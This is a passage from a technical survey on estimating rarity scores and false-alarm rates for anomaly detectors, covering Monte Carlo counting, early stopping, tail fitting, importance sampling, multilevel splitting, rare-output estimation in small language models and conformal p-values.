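In *Principled Sampling for Anomaly Detection*, Juba, Musco and colleagues (2015) applied this bound to anomaly detectors for web files. They ran the detectors on files that they treated as harmless, so every hit counted as a false alarm. If 46,052 files produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% with 99% confidence. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 percentage points requires over 264 million files under their formula, Hoeffding's inequality. It requires so many more because it allows for any rate, including rates near 50%, where the counts vary most.

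| True rarity score | Draws for one expected hit | Draws without a hit that exclude a larger rarity (95% confidence) | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 3,100 | 102,000 |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 3.1 million | 105 million |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 3.2 billion | 107 billion |

If generating and scoring a draw takes a millisecond, the draws in the last column take under 2 minutes for 10 bits, 29 hours for 20 bits and 3.4 years for 30 bits. Wu and Hilton needed reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or about 17 to 30 bits, and obtained them by running small language models on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs. Even with that many inputs, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ produces only about four hits, so the estimate's relative error is nearly 50%. The estimation methods they were testing were limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few to expect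 even one hit at these probabilities.

Ferragut and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the base-2 logarithm of the number of events, so that the expected number of false alarms is at most one. For a system that processes a million events, the threshold is about 20 bits. A detector with a table of 1,000 draws could never raise an alarm at that threshold. Reaching higher scores without more draws requires either assuming something about the shape of the tail or deliberately simulating rare inputs.

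More draws can also make detection worse, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) reports for permutation tests, which use the same formula. The estimated rarity can take only certain values, so a threshold may fall between two of them. With a threshold of 10 bits and 1,023 draws, an input with no hits scores exactly 10 bits and is flagged. With 2,000 draws, one hit gives slightly less than 10 bits, so the detector still flags only inputs with no hits, but each input has almost twice as many chances to get one. For an input with a true rarity of 1/2,000, the chance of an alarm falls from 60% to 37%. With 2,047 draws, one hit gives exactly 10 bits, and the chance rises to 73%. A threshold of k bits therefore works best when n + 1 is a multiple of 2ᵏ, where n is the number of draws.

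### Drawing from the model or using real inputs

A model can generate as many samples as computing time allows, but these samples can only be used to estimate how rare an input is under that model. If the model is wrong, more samples give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Bridges and colleagues examined a network monitor that fitted a Gaussian to counts of small connection patterns. At a rarity threshold of 0.01, it should have flagged 2 of 200 time windows, but it flagged over 60. Some of the traffic was odd, but the researchers attribute the excess mainly to the model. The fitting method had set aside the 15% most outlying observations, so the Gaussian's tails were too thin.

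A calibration set can replace the model's draws. The count then measures rarity under the reference distribution, which is how often real familiar inputs have surprisals at least as large as the new input's. The argument for adding one to both the count and the number of samples still holds, because a new familiar input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. But calibration inputs are limited. With 10,000 of them, the highest possible score is 13.3 bits, and a threshold of 20 bits requires more than a million.

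Hyndman and Frazier use this approach and include each observation in its own count, so the estimated rarity is never zero, and none of their 2,097 geyser eruptions could have scored above 11 bits. To test the approach with a wrong model, they drew 1,000 values from a standard normal but computed the surprisals from a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. Sampling from the t-distribution would give the value 3 a rarity of about 0.04, or 4.6 bits, when the true figure is 0.0027, or 8.5 bits. Counting the surprisals of the 1,000 values remained accurate, because both densities fall steadily on either side of zero and so rank the values identically. A symmetric model of skewed data, or a model that misses a cluster, can get the order wrong. The false-alarm rate is then still correct, but the flagged inputs aren't the rarest ones.

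When a model's draws replace real inputs, they estimate an input's rarity under the model instead of under the reference distribution. Juba and colleagues show that these two rarities differ by at most the total variation distance Δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If Δ is 1%, an input that the model would almost never produce could still have a true rarity of 1%, so the bound cannot support any score above 6.6 bits. A score of 20 bits requires Δ to be below one in a million. This is a worst case, and the model may be much more accurate in the part of the tail that matters, but a calibration set of 10,000 inputs can check that accuracy only up to about 13 bits.

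### One table for all inputs, or fresh draws

If the surprisals all come from one fixed distribution, the sorted table has to be built only once. A million surprisals take up 8 megabytes, and finding an input's place among them takes about 20 comparisons. Most of the computation is in generating and scoring the draws, which happens before deployment.

However, all inputs then share the table's errors. Suppose a table holds 1,000 draws and the detector flags inputs with an estimated rarity of 0.01 or less, meaning those whose surprisal exceeds the tenth largest in the table. Averaged over possible tables, the probability that a familiar input exceeds that entry is 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A single table therefore gives about 10,000 false alarms in a million familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of about 3,100. With fresh draws for each input, the standard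 deviation would be only about 100. The error in a table's false alarm rate lasts as long as the table is in use, and error bands for the whole table can limit that error only if the table is large enough.

A single table also fails when the distribution of surprisals depends on context. Suppose a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 1 by day and 10 by night, with both equally common. A daytime reading 3 away from its mean has a rarity of 0.0027, or 8.5 bits. But night readings have higher surprisals because they are more spread out, and 3.6% of them have a higher surprisal than this daytime reading. A table that mixes day and night would therefore give it a rarity of about 0.019, or only 5.7 bits.

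Each context therefore needs its own draws. Hyndman and Frazier note that their results apply to conditional models if the context is held fixed. Fischer and Ramdas give the example of a medical trial in which each patient's chance of treatment depends on known characteristics. Shuffling treatments between patients would be wrong, so one has to redraw each treatment from that patient's own probabilities. With a few contexts, such as day and night, separate tables are enough. When nearly every context is new, as with the prompts of a language model, there may be no calibration inputs with the same context, so the only option is to draw from the model.

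Some models cannot generate independent draws. An energy-based model, for instance, gives densities only up to an unknown constant. The constant doesn't affect rarity, because it shifts all surprisals equally, but estimating rarity still requires draws. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) reviews a solution that Besag and Clifford proposed in 1989. Their method runs a Markov chain, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the model's, backwards from the input for a fixed number of steps. It then runs many separate chains forwards from that point for the same number of steps. If the input came from the model, it is statistically interchangeable with the end points of these chains, so the formula with the added ones still applies.

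### Stopping early on ordinary inputs

Drawing fresh samples for every input becomes practical if sampling stops early for ordinary inputs. An input with a rarity of 0.4 produces hits almost immediately, so it doesn't take a million draws to find that it is ordinary. The oldest stopping rule in Stoepker and Castro's survey, published by Besag and Clifford in 1991, fixes a number of hits h and a maximum number of draws M in advance. Sampling stops at the h-th hit or after M draws, whichever comes first. If the h-th hit comes on draw ℓ, before the maximum, the estimated rarity is h/ℓ. Otherwise, it is (b + 1)/(M + 1), where b is the number of hits.

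The estimate h/ℓ doesn't need an added 1. A familiar input has fewer than h hits after t draws only if its surprisal is among the h highest of the t + 1 surprisals, counting its own, which has probability h/(t + 1). So the probability that h/ℓ is at most h/(t + 1) is exactly h/(t + 1), as it should be for a p-value.

Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of draws. With h = 10 and M = 1,048,575, just enough to reach 20 bits, a familiar input takes about 125 draws on average. Its estimated rarity has a relative error of around 32%, or roughly half a bit, which hardly matters for an ordinary input. An input with a true score of 20 bits still uses all M draws. *CircaFMM* (2026), a method for finding daily rhythms in gene activity, uses this rule because it must refit a model for every draw. Even when it stops early, it reports (b + 1)/(n + 1), which is still safe because it is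 slightly larger than h/ℓ.

Stopping as soon as the result looks convincing can raise the false-alarm rate. Stoepker and Castro describe an analyst who plans 1,000 draws for a test at the 5% level and sees no hits in the first 30. Stopping there would be premature, because an input with a true rarity of 5% would produce no hits in 30 draws 21% of the time. Stopping as soon as (b + 1)/(n + 1) drops to 0.05 also produces too many false alarms. A familiar input has a 5% chance of no hits in the first 19 draws, which already reaches the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows, and every later check adds to it.

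*Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) makes it safe to stop Besag and Clifford's procedure at any time, by assuming that every further draw would have been a hit until the total reached h. After t draws with b hits, the estimate is h/(t + h − b). This estimate is cautious. With h = 10 and no hits in 990 draws, it gives 6.6 bits, while a fixed sample of that size would give almost 10.

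Fischer and Ramdas use betting to let sampling stop early. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each draw on whether it will be a hit. If the input is familiar and there were b hits in the first t − 1 draws, the next draw is a hit with probability (b + 1)/(t + 1), and the payouts make every bet fair at those odds. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so the detector can raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches that level. For a threshold of 10 bits, the level is 1,024 dollars. The most aggressive strategy bets everything against a hit on every draw. Until the first hit, this multiplies the wealth by 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, giving n + 1 dollars after n draws. No strategy can earn more from a run without hits, so betting has the same ceiling of log₂(n + 1) bits.

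In Fischer and Ramdas's simulations, their more careful strategies stopped sooner than Besag and Clifford's rule without detecting less. But Stoepker and Castro point out that the p-value from the most refined of these converges to either α or 1, so it gives a decision but no usable score. Axel Gandy's rule keeps sampling until the chance that its decision differs from the one unlimited draws would give is below a chosen limit. It stops quickly for inputs far from the threshold, but will probably never stop for an input exactly at the threshold.

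Stoepker and Castro propose a method that estimates the rarity. After each draw, it updates an upper confidence limit whose chance of ever falling below the true rarity is at most ε. The estimate is the lowest limit so far plus ε, so it never goes up. The analyst can stop at any time or continue later. With unlimited draws, the estimate converges to the rarity plus ε, so the score cannot exceed log₂(1/ε). With ε = 0.001, the maximum score is about 10 bits, and a score of 20 bits requires an ε below one in a million.

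## Scoring inputs rarer than the sample can show

Counting hits in n draws can't give a score above log₂(n + 1) bits, so a higher score needs other information. One option is to assume that the tail of the surprisal distribution follows a smooth curve, fit the curve to the largest surprisals in the calibration set, and extrapolate. The other is to oversample rare inputs in simulation and correct for the oversampling, which relies on the model being right about inputs that nobody has observed.

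### Fitting a curve to the largest surprisals

The usual curve is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other values far out in a tail. Trubey and Sansó (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in Extremes*, mention detectors from 2011 and 2021 that applied this theory to the densities from a fitted model. Hyndman and Frazier apply it to surprisals:

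1. Compute the surprisals of the calibration inputs and choose a share β, by default 10%.
2. Set a threshold u that this share of the surprisals exceeds.
3. Subtract u from each surprisal above it, and fit a GPD with scale ω and shape ξ to these excesses.
4. For a new input with a surprisal s above u, estimate the rarity as

β (1 + ξ(s − u)/ω)^(−1/ξ), or β e^(−(s − u)/ω) if ξ = 0.

With ξ = 0, the rarity shrinks by a factor of e for every additional ω of surprisal. With a positive ξ it shrinks more slowly, and with a negative ξ it reaches zero at a finite surprisal.

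Small errors in ξ matter a great deal far from the data. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 calibration surprisals exceed the threshold, and that the fitted scale is 1 nat. If the true shape is near zero, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.03, so the data can hardly distinguish the three shapes in this table:

| Surprisal above the threshold | Score if ξ = −0.06 | Score if ξ = 0 | Score if ξ = 0.06 |
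|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | 8.1 bits | 7.6 bits | 7.3 bits |
| 6 nats | 14.1 bits | 12.0 bits | 10.7 bits |
| 12 nats | 33.9 bits | 20.6 bits | 16.4 bits |

With this calibration set, counting can give a score of at most 13.3 bits. The three curves give similar scores well below that limit, but at 12 nats their scores range from 16 to 34 bits. With ξ = −0.06, any input more than 16.7 nats above the threshold gets a rarity of zero and an infinite score. Counting avoids this fault when one is added to the hit count.

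### What the limit theorem requires

Hyndman and Frazier justify the curve with a limit theorem. As the threshold rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a GPD, and the moments of the surprisal restrict its shape parameter ξ. If the surprisal has an exponential moment, meaning its tail falls off at least exponentially, ξ is 0. If we know only that the surprisal's m-th moment is finite, for some m above 1, ξ lies between 0 and 1/m.

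An earlier version of the paper also covered sub-Gaussian surprisals, whose tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's. It concluded that their maximum follows a reversed Weibull distribution, the limit for negative ξ. The normal distribution is a counterexample, because it is sub-Gaussian but the maximum of many normal draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a Gumbel distribution, the limit for ξ = 0.

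The version of 17 November 2026 drops this claim and adds a regularity condition. The surprisal must have no upper limit, and its density must be smooth and positive far enough into the tail. The slope of the ratio of its tail probability to its density must also converge to a constant, ξ. For a normal variable, this ratio is about 1/t for large t, and its slope tends to 0, so the theorem now gives the correct limit.

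The condition is necessary because moments alone don't guarantee a limit. If a model's outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3, … bits, so the surprisal has a geometric distribution, which has an exponential moment. Yet *An elementary approach to extreme values theory* (2008) proves that no increasing rescaling, linear or not, gives the maximum of geometric variables a non-trivial limit. The largest of n such surprisals is a whole number near log₂ n. Its distribution depends on where log₂ n falls between two whole numbers, so the distribution keeps cycling as n grows. According to *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013), binomial and Poisson variables have no such limit either. The revised theorem excludes all three distributions because they have no density.

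This exclusion matters little in practice. The tail of the geometric surprisal falls in steps, and a smooth curve drawn through it is off by at most one step, a factor of 2 in rarity, or 1 bit. The error is smaller when the steps are finer. *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables* (2015) gives the Gumbel limit for geometric variables whose success probability shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, which makes the steps finer relative to the spread. Hyndman and Frazier suggest that counting may be preferable when the surprisals have pronounced steps or spikes.

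A bigger problem is that the theorem concerns absolute errors in probability, while a score depends on relative errors. If the true rarity is one in 100,000 and the curve gives one in a million, the absolute error is only 0.000009, but the score is 3.3 bits too high. The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be for a given accuracy.

The curve also can't account for anything missing from the calibration set. If one familiar input in 100,000 comes from a faulty sensor and has an enormous surprisal, a calibration set of 10,000 has a 90% chance of including none of these inputs. The fitted curve might then give them scores of 30 bits or more, although their true scores are typically about 18 bits.

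### How well the fitted curve did in experiments

Hyndman and Frazier tested the GPD on the standard normal data that they had scored with a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The GPD and counting both came close to the true rarities. Both also did reasonably well when the data came from the t-distribution and the surprisals from a standard normal.

The reverse case, heavy-tailed data under a normal model, is harder for the GPD. Surprisal under a normal model grows with the square of the value, so the surprisals have an even heavier tail than the data. For data from this t-distribution, the probability of a surprisal above s falls only in proportion to 1/s², which corresponds to ξ = 0.5. Under the t model, surprisal grows only with the logarithm of the value, and ξ is 0 for both kinds of data. Hyndman and Frazier point out that when the surprisals have a heavy tail, ξ is harder to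 estimate and extrapolation is less reliable.

They also drew between 100 and 10,000 pairs of independent gamma variables, which are positive and skewed, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The detector flagged pairs with an estimated rarity of 1% or less, so its false-alarm rate should have been 1%. With 100 pairs, which left only 10 excesses to fit, the GPD's rate was 1.3%. With 500 or more pairs, it was within 0.1 percentage points of the target, so they recommend at least 50 excesses. For counting, they recommend a sample large enough to expect at least 10 inputs beyond the alarm threshold.

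An earlier version compared models and found that a Student-t model did nearly as well as the correct gamma model, while a normal model was noticeably worse even with large samples. It concluded that assuming tails that are too heavy is safer than assuming tails that are too light. The current version also warns that, at a threshold of 0.1%, fitting the curve to the top 20% of surprisals produced too few flags when the model's tails were too light.

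These experiments mostly test whether the curve smooths a noisy count, which is easier than extrapolating. A sample of 1,000 has about ten inputs beyond a 1% threshold. Even a 0.1% threshold corresponds to a score of only about 10 bits, so the results are weak evidence about scores of 20 or 30 bits.

The same is true of the applications to real data. Hyndman and Frazier examined 31,648 French death rates, by age and sex, from 1816 to 1999. They used a threshold of 1% and kept a flag only if at least three age groups of the same sex were flagged in the same year. The current version reports 309 flags with the GPD and 287 with counting (an earlier version reported 289 with the GPD). These totals are weak evidence, because a 1% threshold estimated from the same data will select about 316 values whatever the data contain. The dates are better evidence, because the flags coincide with the cholera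 outbreaks of 1832 and 1849, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the influenza of 1918.

Of the 2,097 Old Faithful eruptions, the GPD flagged 12, and counting flagged the same 12 plus 8 more. Hyndman and Frazier attribute the difference to noise in the count near the threshold and suggest computing both estimates as a check.

### Importance sampling

If the model can assign probabilities to inputs, one can look for rare inputs directly instead of waiting for them to turn up. Importance sampling does this with a second distribution, q, which produces them often:

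1. Draw n inputs from q.
2. Compute the surprisal of each under the original model p, and find the hits, the draws whose surprisal is at least as large as the new input's.
3. Give each hit the weight p(x)/q(x), and every other draw the weight 0.
4. Average the n weights to estimate the rarity.

As in the density estimate for VAEs, dividing by q keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as q can produce every input that counts as a hit.

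For example, the value 6 under a standard normal has a rarity of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 28.9 bits. Let q be a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at 6. Half its draws are above 6, and a draw at exactly 6 has a weight of e^(−18), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 draws, the estimated probability of a value above 6 has a relative error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 150 billion draws to reach the same relative error.

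But this estimate is only half the rarity, because values below −6 are just as improbable and q will almost never produce one. The resulting score is 1 bit too high, and the error can't be detected from the 1,000 weights. In one dimension, the obvious remedy is to draw half the inputs from a second normal distribution centred at −6. An image or a text can be improbable in far more ways, and it is easy to choose a q that misses some of them.

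### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches rare inputs in stages, so nobody has to design q in advance. It splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. The chance of a surprisal above 30 bits, say, equals the chance of one above 20 bits times the chance that a surprisal above 20 bits is also above 30. The procedure is:

1. Draw N inputs from the model and compute their surprisals.
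2. Set a level that a fixed share of the inputs exceeds, such as one in eight.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Change each copy by many small random steps that preserve the model's distribution, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The copies turn into different inputs that all exceed the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the new input's surprisal, then multiply the shares that survived.

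If one input in eight survives each of ten levels, the estimated rarity is (1/8)¹⁰ = 2⁻³⁰, which gives a score of 30 bits. With 1,000 inputs and 100 random steps per input at each level, this takes about a million evaluations of the model. Plain sampling needs over a billion draws to produce one hit on average.

Ideally, the inputs at each level are independent draws, and each level then adds about 7/N to the relative variance of the estimate. Ten levels add 70/N, so with N = 1,000 the relative error is about 26%, or 0.4 bits. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows that for a given number of levels, the variance is lowest when the levels are evenly spaced in probability. If one of the ten steps had a probability of 2⁻¹², probably none of the 1,000 inputs would pass it.

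Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is unbiased regardless of how many inputs each round discards. Their proof assumes that the replacements are exact draws from the model restricted to inputs above the level. Random steps produce such draws only approximately, and with too few steps the population consists of near-duplicates.

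An unbiased estimate can still be too small in most runs. Suppose that a model's improbable images are either blurred or scrambled. At the first level, only one in 10,000 is scrambled, but at the last level nine in ten are. A population of 1,000 will probably start without any scrambled images, and small steps are unlikely to turn a blurred image into a scrambled one. The run then measures only the blurred images, so its estimated probability is ten times too small and its score is 3.3 bits too high. Most repeat runs would give similar results because they would also miss the scrambled images. The average is correct only because an occasional run includes a scrambled image and gives a much larger estimate.

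### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton ran the most detailed tests of these methods on language models, but they estimated a different probability, that of a model ranking a particular token first when given a random input from a specified distribution. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and English words in random order. In each case they tested up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

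Two of their methods use importance sampling. One samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that together raise the score.

The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal numbers. A simple baseline fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each sample's internal activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off, and it still performed worse than importance sampling.

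Wu and Hilton scored an estimate ρ̂ of a true probability ρ by the Itakura–Saito loss, ρ/ρ̂ − ln(ρ/ρ̂) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too small and 1.4 for one ten times too large. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returned whenever it found no input that produced the target. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. After this adjustment, both kinds of importance sampling had lower loss than QLD, and the normal-curve baseline was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

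In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark without the adjustment, which nobody could make in deployment because it requires the answers. Their loss is

ρ^(α−2) ∫ (t − ρ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from ρ to ρ̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α determines which errors give a larger loss. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor give about the same loss, which is about 16 for a hundredfold error. At α = 2, the loss is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss, so it is larger for underestimates.

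They also introduced a splitting method. Text is awkward to change in small steps, so the method works on the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its output. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to them and starts with a population of 2,000 sets of these numbers. At each level it keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies 900 steps. At 40% per level, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

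Average losses for the models with one, two and four layers were:

| Method | Wu and Hilton, adjusted | Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | Parulekar and Liu, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 / 1.70 / 1.92 | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.48 | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| QLD | 1.70 / 2.09 / 2.16 | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
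| Splitting | not tested | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

Importance sampling fell from first place to last, largely because of its zero estimates. How far it fell depends on ε, which sets the penalty for a zero. Splitting did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but QLD did best when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. Part of splitting's lead may be due to noise in the reference probabilities. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable ones, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. Splitting was also far slower, taking 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model compared with 1.3 for QLD.

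Even the best average loss, 17, is what one would get if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110. A few very large errors dominate these averages. Parulekar and Liu traced the worst underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the internal numbers. On 12 hexadecimal targets, a normal distribution produced 11 estimates that were at least 1,000 times too small, while a very heavy-tailed one produced none.

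The usual checks did not reveal the errors. The random steps explored each level well, and repeated runs typically agreed to within about 25%, even though the estimates for some tokens were wrong by several orders of magnitude. Agreement between runs shows only that the method accurately measured the distribution it was given, and in this case it was given the wrong distribution.

### Applying these methods to rarity scores

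These studies estimate how often random inputs produce a given output, while rarity is the probability that a random input has at least a given surprisal. Both are probabilities that a draw from a known distribution meets some condition, so the same methods can estimate rarity if one ranks draws by surprisal instead of by how close they come to producing a token. With splitting, a single run gives a rarity for every surprisal level it passes. When one table serves all inputs, a run that reaches a rarity of 30 bits can replace a table of a billion draws.

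The accuracy figures don't carry over so easily to texts drawn from a language model. Both studies used inputs of at most a few dozen tokens, with each token chosen independently. A language model's texts can be much longer, and each token depends on those before it. One could use importance sampling, drawing texts from a flattened version of the model, but each text's weight is a product of one factor per token. If the logarithms of these factors vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 16 nats over 1,000 tokens, and a few draws dominate the average.

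Overestimating a probability is also safer in an audit than in an anomaly detector. Parulekar and Liu point out that underestimates can miss real failures, so an audit for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. In an anomaly detector, underestimating an input's probability makes its score too high and causes false alarms, whereas overestimating it can hide an unfamiliar input. QLD's tendency to overestimate would therefore cause the detector to miss anomalies.

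Like plain sampling from the model, targeted simulation measures rarity under the model, not under the reference distribution. One can check its estimates in the part of the tail that plain sampling reaches. Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ because plain sampling can estimate those directly. With a relative error of around 10%, one can check a splitting table up to about 13 bits using a million plain draws from the model, or up to about 7 bits using 10,000 real inputs.

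## Setting the alarm threshold and guaranteeing the false-alarm rate

An input that comes from the model has a rarity score of k bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so we can choose an alarm threshold to limit the false-alarm rate. A threshold of 10 bits gives at most one false alarm per 1,024 such inputs on average, whatever the model's distribution. Ferragut and colleagues included this inequality in the claims of their patent, and Bridges and colleagues worked out when it is exact.

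### Why the guarantee holds

Let β = 2⁻ᵏ, so the detector flags every input with a rarity of at most β. Suppose y has the highest density of the flagged inputs. Then the flagged inputs are exactly those with a density of at most p(y). The probability of drawing one of them is, by definition, the rarity of y, which is at most β.

There may be no densest flagged input, because the densities can approach a limit without reaching it. In that case, we can take a sequence of flagged inputs whose densities rise towards the limit. For each one, the set of inputs with equal or lower density has total probability at most β. These sets grow along the sequence and together cover all the flagged inputs, so the flagged inputs also have total probability at most β.

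Adding up these probabilities gives the alert-rate theorem of Bridges and colleagues. If N inputs come from the model, the expected number of alarms is at most βN. An analyst who can examine M alarms among N inputs sets β to M/N, which means a threshold of log₂(N/M) bits. The analyst doesn't need to know the model's shape. The bound also holds for thousands of models that change after every input, as long as each input comes from the model in use when it arrives. But the theorem limits only the expected number of alarms, so a burst of odd inputs can still produce a burst of alarms.

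Thresholds on raw surprisal have a much weaker guarantee, from Markov's inequality. The inequality says that a nonnegative quantity has a probability of at most 1/c of reaching c times its mean. For a discrete model, the mean surprisal is the entropy H, so the probability that surprisal reaches s is at most H/s. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, H is 10 bits, and the bound guarantees a false-alarm rate of 0.1% only if the threshold is at least 10,000 bits, even though no outcome has a surprisal above 10 bits.

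Applying Markov's inequality to 1/p(x) gives a better bound. The mean of 1/p(x) is the number of possible outcomes, so the chance of a surprisal of k bits or more is at most that number times 2⁻ᵏ. For the 1,024 outcomes, a threshold of 20 bits is enough. But there are 2^1,204,224 possible 224 × 224 colour images with 8 bits per value, so the threshold for them would have to exceed 1.2 million bits. For a normal distribution, the mean of 1/p(x) is infinite, so the bound is useless.

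### Alarm rates that discrete models cannot produce

The rarity bound is exact only at some thresholds. In the model with three outcomes of probability 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the only possible rarities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1. A threshold of 0.1 flags nothing, and every threshold from 1/6 up to just below 1/2 flags one input in six. The detector can flag exactly 10% of inputs only by flagging the rarest outcome at random 60% of the time. If all outcomes are equally likely, the detector flags either everything or nothing.

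Continuous models have the same problem if their density is flat over some region. A normal density has no flat regions, so every false-alarm rate is possible and the expected number of alarms is exactly βN. The alarm count can therefore be used to test a normal model. Too many alarms suggest that its tails are too thin, and too few suggest that they are too thick. With a discrete model, only too many alarms are informative, because the expected count may be well below the limit.

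### Two tests on network traffic

Bridges and colleagues first tested the theorem on their synthetic network data. The 2,492 detectors produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, or about 4,650 a minute. Keeping alerts to one a minute therefore requires a rarity threshold of 0.000215, or 12.2 bits. At that threshold, the detectors raised 0.64 alerts a minute. A threshold of 0.003, the usual three-sigma rule, gave about 14 alerts a minute, and 0.02 gave about 50.

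The alert rate stayed within the budget even though the theorem doesn't cover data that includes an attack. About 86% of the alerts were for attack traffic, so ordinary traffic caused about one false alarm every 11 minutes. Much of the gap below the budget probably comes from the discrete models, which often cannot reach the permitted rate.

The true-positive rate was only 0.4%, but the full budget of 337 alerts could have covered at most 0.7% of the attack records, which numbered about 46,000 judging by the published rates. An analyst also doesn't need an alert for every record. The attack began with a port scan, which caused a clear spike in alerts.

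When the number of events isn't known in advance, the threshold can change with the volume of traffic. Bridges and colleagues set it every minute by dividing the permitted number of alerts by the number of scores in the previous minute. This gave 0.43 alerts a minute on average, with nearly 50 at the start of the attack. They report that precision, the share of alerts that were for attack traffic, fell from 86% to 32%. But other rates in the same table imply a precision of about 68%, so the 32% is probably the share of alerts that were false.

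Attackers can also manipulate an adaptive threshold. They can flood the network to push the rarity threshold towards zero and hide the events that matter. Bridges and colleagues suggest a separate detector for the traffic rate to prevent this. Zohrevand and Glässer describe a slower attack on detectors that keep learning, in which the attacker feeds them slightly unusual data until the threshold has moved far enough to let the real attack through.

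In the second test, on real traffic from an office of about 50 researchers, a Gaussian model gave over 60 alerts instead of two. Because a Gaussian has no flat regions, two is the exact expected number, not just an upper limit. Bridges and colleagues treat such an excess as a sign that the model needs refitting.

### The cost of a wrong model

The total variation distance Δ, which limits the error in a single rarity, also limits how much a wrong model can raise the false-alarm rate. If the model gives the flagged inputs a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, the reference distribution gives them at most

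2⁻ᵏ + Δ.

Raising the threshold shrinks only the first term, so a Δ of 0.1% could add as many as 1,000 false alarms per million inputs, no matter how high the threshold is.

The inequality also gives a lower limit on the model's error, Δ, from an observed false-alarm rate. The office monitor flagged about 30% of windows at a threshold of 1%, so Δ was at least about 0.29 if all the windows count as familiar. But a false-alarm guarantee needs an upper limit on Δ, and there is no practical way to get a useful one for images or text.

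### Ranking a new input against familiar ones

The fix is to use the model only to rank inputs, and to estimate rarity from n calibration inputs instead of samples from the model. The estimate p̂ is still (b + 1)/(n + 1), but b now counts the calibration inputs whose surprisal is at least as large as the new input's. Statisticians call this estimate a conformal p-value.

The false-alarm guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new familiar input to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however one reorders them. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The proof is short, and it allows for ties:

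1. List all n + 1 surprisals, including the new one. Call an entry extreme if at most m entries, counting itself, are at least as large.
2. At most m entries can be extreme, because all the extreme entries are at least as large as the smallest extreme entry.
3. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to occupy any position in the list, so it is extreme with probability at most m/(n + 1).
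4. The new input is extreme exactly when p̂ ≤ m/(n + 1). So for any threshold t, the chance that p̂ ≤ t is at most t.

The false-alarm rate is at most t whatever the scores measure, whether they are surprisals under a terrible model, Mahalanobis distances or random numbers. However, a detector with a useless score will rarely detect out-of-distribution inputs.

The score must treat calibration inputs and new inputs alike. A model usually gives lower surprisals to the inputs it was fitted to than to fresh ones, so calibrating on the training data would cause too many false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by splitting the familiar data into a training part and a calibration part. Unfamiliar inputs in the calibration set make alarms rarer. If ten of 1,000 calibration inputs are unfamiliar and have the highest surprisals,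 a new input that ranks below them can score at most 6.5 bits.

Exchangeability often fails in practice. Images collected in summer are not exchangeable with images that arrive in winter. Measurements taken close together in time also tend to be similar. In the French death rates, Hyndman and Frazier found that a surprisal in the top 10% was followed by another the next year 25% of the time. With such data, false alarms tend to come in clusters, and a calibration set is less informative than its size suggests.

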